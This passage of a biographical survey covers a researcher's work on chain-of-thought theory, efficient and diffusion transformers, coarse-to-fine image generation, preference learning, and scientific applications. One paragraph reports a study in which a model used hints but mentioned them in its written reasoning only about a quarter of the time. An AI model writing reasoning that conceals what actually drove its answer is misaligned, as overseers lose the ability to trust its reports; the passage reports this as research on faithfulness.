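Feng and colleagues also studied dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order, reusing earlier answers. For example, it can find the edit distance between two strings, which is the lowest cost of turning one into the other by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. The model fills in a table of costs for the beginnings of the two strings, and each entry depends on at most three earlier entries and two letters. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant size can write out the whole table and the answer. The theorem holds for any such problem in which the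 number of entries grows at most polynomially, each entry depends on a limited number of earlier entries and input tokens, and a small fixed network can calculate each new entry.

This class includes problems that are probably much harder to do in parallel than arithmetic. One is deciding whether a given set of grammar rules can produce a given string. That problem is P-complete, so an efficient parallel method for it would give one for every problem solvable in polynomial time.

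### The experiments

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks: arithmetic with four to six operations, equations with three to five unknowns, edit distance for strings averaging 12 to 20 letters, and the longest increasing subsequence (the longest rising sequence that can be made by deleting numbers from a list) for lists of 50 to 100 numbers. They used a million training examples and 100,000 test examples for each task and size.

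Three-layer models trained on written solutions reached almost perfect accuracy on every task at every size. Solving equations with five unknowns meant writing about 500 tokens without a mistake that spoiled the answer. Models with three, four or five layers trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, and did worst on the equations. Extra layers usually helped, but the accuracy of these models fell sharply as the problems grew.

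The models also learned well from faulty training data. For arithmetic with ten operations, accuracy fell only from 100% to 95.8% when the researchers removed 30% of the intermediate steps and replaced one token at random in 30% of the remaining steps. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

These results agree with the theory but do not test the impossibility theorem. The theorem implies that, for any given depth and polynomial limit on width, direct answers fail at some problem length, but it does not imply that they fail at six operations. It does not cover edit distance or increasing subsequences. The comparison also favoured the models that wrote steps, because training corrected them on every token of the solution and corrected the direct models only on the answer. The direct models may have failed because they had less to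 learn from, even if suitable weights existed.

### How far the result reaches

Two other groups obtained broader results at about the same time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that written steps add little to a transformer's power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. With polynomially many steps, and a slight change to the usual normalisation, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma proved that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates, even at a fixed precision. These steps can be the outputs of individual gates, which most readers could not interpret. Feng and colleagues covered fewer problems but showed that steps in ordinary mathematical notation are enough for arithmetic and equations.

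All these theorems concern expressive power, not training. In the experiments, training succeeded with a million worked solutions for each task. Developers of current models also use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for a correct final answer without showing it any steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that such rewards can teach a transformer to reason in steps, but only if the training data are suitable. Nirmit Joshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that when a model applies the same rule at every step, the number of examples required to learn the rule need not grow with the number of steps.

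It is also unclear how much trained models rely on general rules. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that written steps make a model imitate patterns of reasoning from its training data. That year, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that the models' step-by-step answers broke down when test problems differed from the training problems in task, length or format. Feng and colleagues' model succeeded with 16 to 18 operations, but that is only slightly more than the 15 in training, so it is weak evidence that the model had learned arithmetic in general.

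In the theorem's construction, the written steps are the calculation. A real model may compute an answer in its layers and then write a plausible derivation. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes chains of thought as a promising record of what a system is thinking, but calls making them more faithful and complete "highly nontrivial". The theorem doesn't help with this because it doesn't identify which of the many possible sets of weights a model has.

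### Cheaper attention, lower precision and parallel writing

Long chains of thought take a lot of computation in a standard transformer because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the work of writing L tokens grows as L². A sparse transformer attends only to selected tokens, which reduces the work to L√L, and a linear transformer replaces attention with running totals, which reduces it to L. Yang, Ackermann and colleagues (2024), in *Do Efficient Transformers Really Save Computation?*, proved that on general dynamic programming problems, both designs need a width that grows at least as fast as √L, which brings the total work back to about L². A linear transformer, for example, keeps its running totals in a table whose size is roughly the width squared, so storing L separate results requires a width of at least about √L. The sparse design still saves work if each step depends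 only on about the last √L steps.

Developers also save computation by storing numbers with fewer bits. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied models that write the answer directly and, like real ones, split long numbers into tokens of a few digits. They proved that if the precision is fixed, for example at 4 or 8 bits, a transformer of fixed depth cannot add up long lists of numbers unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. One neuron cannot hold the running total, because a thousand digits can add up to 9,000 and eight bits can represent only 256 values. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer of constant size is enough. Unlike the 2023 theorem, this impossibility result needs no unproved assumption. It relies on a 1987 proof that circuits of fixed depth and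 polynomial size cannot compute a majority without majority gates.

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and save time by filling in several at each step. They choose each token independently of the others filled in at that step. If two blanks must hold the same digit, and 0 and 1 are equally likely, filling both at once gives a mismatch half the time.

Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, proved that the number of steps a diffusion language model needs depends on how quality is measured. For simple languages in which each token depends only on the few before it, the number of steps needed for nearly optimal perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts individual tokens, does not depend on the length of the text. But they also constructed a language with 16 tokens for which the number of steps must grow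 in proportion to the length to keep the whole sequence free of errors. This matters for reasoning because a single wrong token can make a chain of thought fail. One diffusion step also usually takes more computation than generating one token with an ordinary language model, so diffusion saves no computation on such a language. Natural language may not require as many steps, but in the group's experiments, correct answers to school mathematics problems also took many steps, while a few were enough for fluent text.

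## Work, students and public statements since 2024

In 2024 Wang and researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, published a paper on an image generator, and the paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS. His group also continued its work on learning from human preferences, and it applied neural networks to chemistry and medicine.

### Images from coarse to fine

Language models write tokens from left to right, and some image generators work the same way. They turn a picture into a grid of tokens, each standing for a small patch, and predict the grid row by row. This order works poorly for pictures. A patch is closely related to the one directly below it, but in a 16 × 16 grid the model predicts that one 16 steps later. The model also has to finish the top of the picture before it starts on the bottom, and the whole picture takes 256 steps. By 2024 the best generators mostly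 used diffusion instead, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps.

*Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) kept step-by-step prediction but ordered the steps by resolution. Its first author, Keyu Tian, was a Peking University student and an intern at ByteDance, and Wang was one of two corresponding authors.

Their method first encodes the picture as a 16 × 16 grid of features, each a list of numbers. It shrinks this grid to a single cell, replaces the cell with the closest of 4,096 stored entries, enlarges the result to full size and subtracts it from the original grid. It then shrinks what is left to 2 × 2 cells and does the same again, and so on up to the full 16 × 16. This turns the picture into ten maps of tokens, r₁ to r₁₀, and each map records what the coarser ones missed. A transformer learns to predict each map from all the coarser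 ones:

p(r₁, …, r₁₀) = p(r₁) · p(r₂ | r₁) · … · p(r₁₀ | r₁, …, r₉).

The model produces all the tokens of a map at once, so generating the ten maps takes only ten steps, even though they hold 680 tokens compared with 256 in the row-by-row order. Within a map, the model picks each token independently of the others, as diffusion language models do within a step, so neighbouring patches can clash. The coarser maps reduce this risk by fixing the overall layout first.

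Tian and colleagues proved that for an n × n grid, total computation falls from order n⁶ to order n⁴. The n⁶ figure assumes that a row-by-row model recomputes every attention score at every step, but programs normally store earlier results, which already reduces the total to order n⁴. Most of the practical gain therefore comes from running ten large steps on parallel hardware instead of 256 small ones in sequence.

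The main test was to generate 256 × 256 images of given ImageNet classes. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID, lower is better), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after an image-recognition network has processed them. The table compares the new models (VAR) with VQGAN, which generates an image row by row; two diffusion transformers (DiT); and StyleGAN-XL, which generates an image in one pass.

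| Model | Parameters | FID | Steps | Time per image (largest VAR = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 227 million | 18.65 | 256 | 19 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 675 million | 2.27 | 250 | 45 |
| L-DiT-3B | 3 billion | 2.10 | 250 | over 45 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 166 million | 2.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| VAR, small | 310 million | 3.30 | 10 | 0.4 |
| VAR, largest | 2 billion | 1.92 | 10 | 1 |

According to the paper's abstract, FID improved from 18.65 to 1.73 and generation became 20 times as fast. The 1.73 comes from the largest model with rejection sampling, which generates extra images and discards the poor ones. Several other refinements and a ninefold increase in size also contributed. In a fairer comparison, between two models of about the same size without these extras, the change of order alone cut FID from 18.65 to 5.22 and the time per image by almost 99%. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score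 1.78, so a lower FID does not always mean more realistic images.

The researchers also trained twelve models with between 18 million and 2 billion parameters. The test loss on the finest map fell in proportion to N^(−0.23), where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the size reduced the loss by about 15%. Language models follow similar laws, which developers use to predict a larger model's performance before paying to train it.

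In 2024, NeurIPS gave best paper awards to two of the 4,037 papers in its main track (NeurIPS, 2024). The committee praised the paper's method of turning images into tokens and its scaling results. It called the results "competitive" with diffusion, a more cautious claim than the paper's own.

In November 2024 ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology, alleging that he had tampered with code to disrupt a research project's model training (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology, and ByteDance's appeal was pending in October 2026 (凤凰网, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards* (2024) that the award committees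 judged papers on scientific merit "without making separate considerations on authorship".

The original method generated images from class names, not from written descriptions. In December 2024, Jian Han and colleagues at ByteDance described Infinity, a model that extended the method to text prompts. It produced a 1024 × 1024 image in 0.8 seconds, 2.6 times as fast as the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and scored higher on two benchmarks. During training, the researchers put errors into the coarser maps so that the model would learn to correct them in the finer ones.

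Coarse-to-fine prediction has proved a fast way to generate images, but its early lead in quality over diffusion did not last. In October 2025, Boyang Zheng and colleagues at New York University beat the 2024 ImageNet result, reaching an FID of 1.13 with a diffusion transformer that used a better image encoder.

### Learning from human preferences

Developers train language models partly on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same question, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Wang's group has studied how many comparisons this method needs and how to make better use of them.

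In *Human-in-the-loop* (2022), Xiaoyu Chen, Han Zhong and colleagues, including Wang, analysed a learner that receives no numerical rewards. In each round, it tries two policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and a person says which resulting sequence of actions is better. The learner does not know how its surroundings will respond or what the person likes. The researchers assume that a best policy exists, meaning one the person would prefer to any other at least half the time.

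The algorithm keeps every model of the environment and of the person's preferences that still fits the data, allowing for chance. It discards any policy that some other policy beats under every one of these models. From the remaining policies, it tries the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. Each round therefore either compares two good policies or gives the learner new information.

Chen and colleagues proved that after K rounds, the learner's total shortfall compared with the best policy is at most of order √K, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of actions per attempt and the complexity of the models. The average shortfall per round is therefore at most of order 1/√K, so four times as many comparisons halve this bound. Earlier theory covered only problems small enough to list every situation in a table. The new result also applies when a model has to generalise between situations,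 and for linear models a matching lower bound shows it is nearly the best possible. The theorem limits the number of comparisons needed but not the computing time, and searching through all policies in this way would be infeasible for a language model.

*DPO Meets PPO* (2024), by Zhong, Guhao Feng and colleagues, including Wang, deals with language models directly. In the standard method, the reward model gives one score to the whole answer, and an algorithm called PPO has to assign credit to the individual tokens, of which there may be several hundred. This can be very inefficient. Suppose an answer has five tokens, with ten options for each, and only one complete answer earns a reward. Finding it by trial and error can take 100,000 attempts, but 50 would be enough if each correct token earned its own reward.

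People compare only whole answers, however, so the token rewards have to come from somewhere else. Zhong and colleagues take them from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It uses a fact about the best model π* under the usual training objective, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, π_ref. For a question x and an answer y, the reward must satisfy

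r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x,

where β is the strength of the penalty. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Reinforced Token Optimization, the new method, first trains a model with DPO and then uses these terms as rewards. The reward for the token yₜ is

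β₁ log(π_DPO(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)/π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)).

With β₁ = 0.1, a token whose probability DPO has raised from 0.10 to 0.30 scores 0.11, and one whose probability has dropped from 0.20 to 0.05 scores −0.14. Each score includes both the token's own contribution and the change in how good the rest of the answer is likely to be. Over a whole answer, these changes cancel out except for a term that depends only on the question, so they don't affect which answer is best.

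PPO then trains the language model on the token rewards, minus a penalty, weighted by β₂, for moving away from π_ref. The last token's reward also includes the ordinary reward model's score for the whole answer. Without that score, and with β₁ equal to β₂, the optimal model would be the DPO model itself, and the second stage of training would achieve nothing. Any improvement on DPO therefore has to come from the score or from giving the token rewards more weight than the penalty.

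In the group's experiments, the method beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks measure how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model, as judged by another language model, so the gains are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer. Zhong and colleagues also proved that an idealised version of the method finds a nearly optimal model from a limited number of comparisons, if these include answers similar to the best ones.

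*BRiTE* (2025), a later paper with Zhong as first author and Wang as a co-author, applied reinforcement learning to chains of thought. It treats the written reasoning as a hidden variable that links a question to its answer. The first stage trains a model to produce reasoning that makes a correct answer likely, and the second trains the language model on that reasoning. On mathematics and programming problems, the method matched or outperformed training on human-written reasoning. The paper addresses how to find suitable weights, which the chain-of-thought theorem had only shown to exist.

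### Chemistry, medicine and model design

In quantum chemistry, a neural network can represent the wave function, which describes the possible positions of a molecule's electrons. Training the network means computing the energy again and again, and the slowest part is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to every electron coordinate. Ruichen Li, Haotian Ye and colleagues, including Wang, found a faster way in *Forward Laplacian* (2023). Their method carries the value, the first derivatives and the Laplacian forward through the network together. If a neuron computes z = φ(u), for example, then

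∇²z = φ′(u)∇²u + φ″(u)|∇u|²,

so each layer needs only what the previous layer has already computed. This made the calculations more than ten times as fast and brought larger molecules within reach. A 2024 paper in Nature Computational Science, by Zhe Li and colleagues, used a network to find wave functions with the correct total spin.

The medical work is mostly about finding and classifying structures in scans. Haojun Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on more than 3.5 million breast ultrasound images and used its output to train diagnostic models. In a test of early cancer diagnosis, their system outperformed all nine radiologists, with sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) 16.5% higher on average. Other projects trace blood vessels and label coronary arteries.

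Wang also co-wrote *TokenFormer* (2025), whose first author was Haiyang Wang. In a standard transformer, the sizes of the weight matrices are fixed, so developers who want a larger model usually train it from scratch. TokenFormer stores its weights as a list of entries and applies them to the input through attention, so developers can enlarge the model by adding entries. The researchers expanded one model in stages from 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It performed about as well as transformers trained from scratch at the larger size and took much less computation to train.

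### Collaborators and public statements

Wang's closest collaborator in recent years has been Di He, who co-wrote 13 of the 26 conference papers that dblp lists for Wang in 2023 and 2024. They also worked together on the 2013 ranking paper. According to the school's website (北京大学智能学院), Di He studied at Peking University, became a principal researcher at Microsoft Research Asia and is now an assistant professor in the same school as Wang. At Microsoft, his team designed Graphormer, a transformer for graphs that won two contests in 2021 on predicting the properties and behaviour of molecules. Wang's group extended Graphormer with a distance-based method for finding cut points in graphs.

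Wang's student Bohang Zhang was first author of the main papers on certified robustness and graph networks. Guhao Feng was first author of the main paper on chain of thought, and Han Zhong was first author of *DPO Meets PPO* and *BRiTE*.

Wang has made no known public statements on AI risk, alignment or regulation, and has given no known interviews about large models. His technical papers do not indicate his opinions on these subjects.
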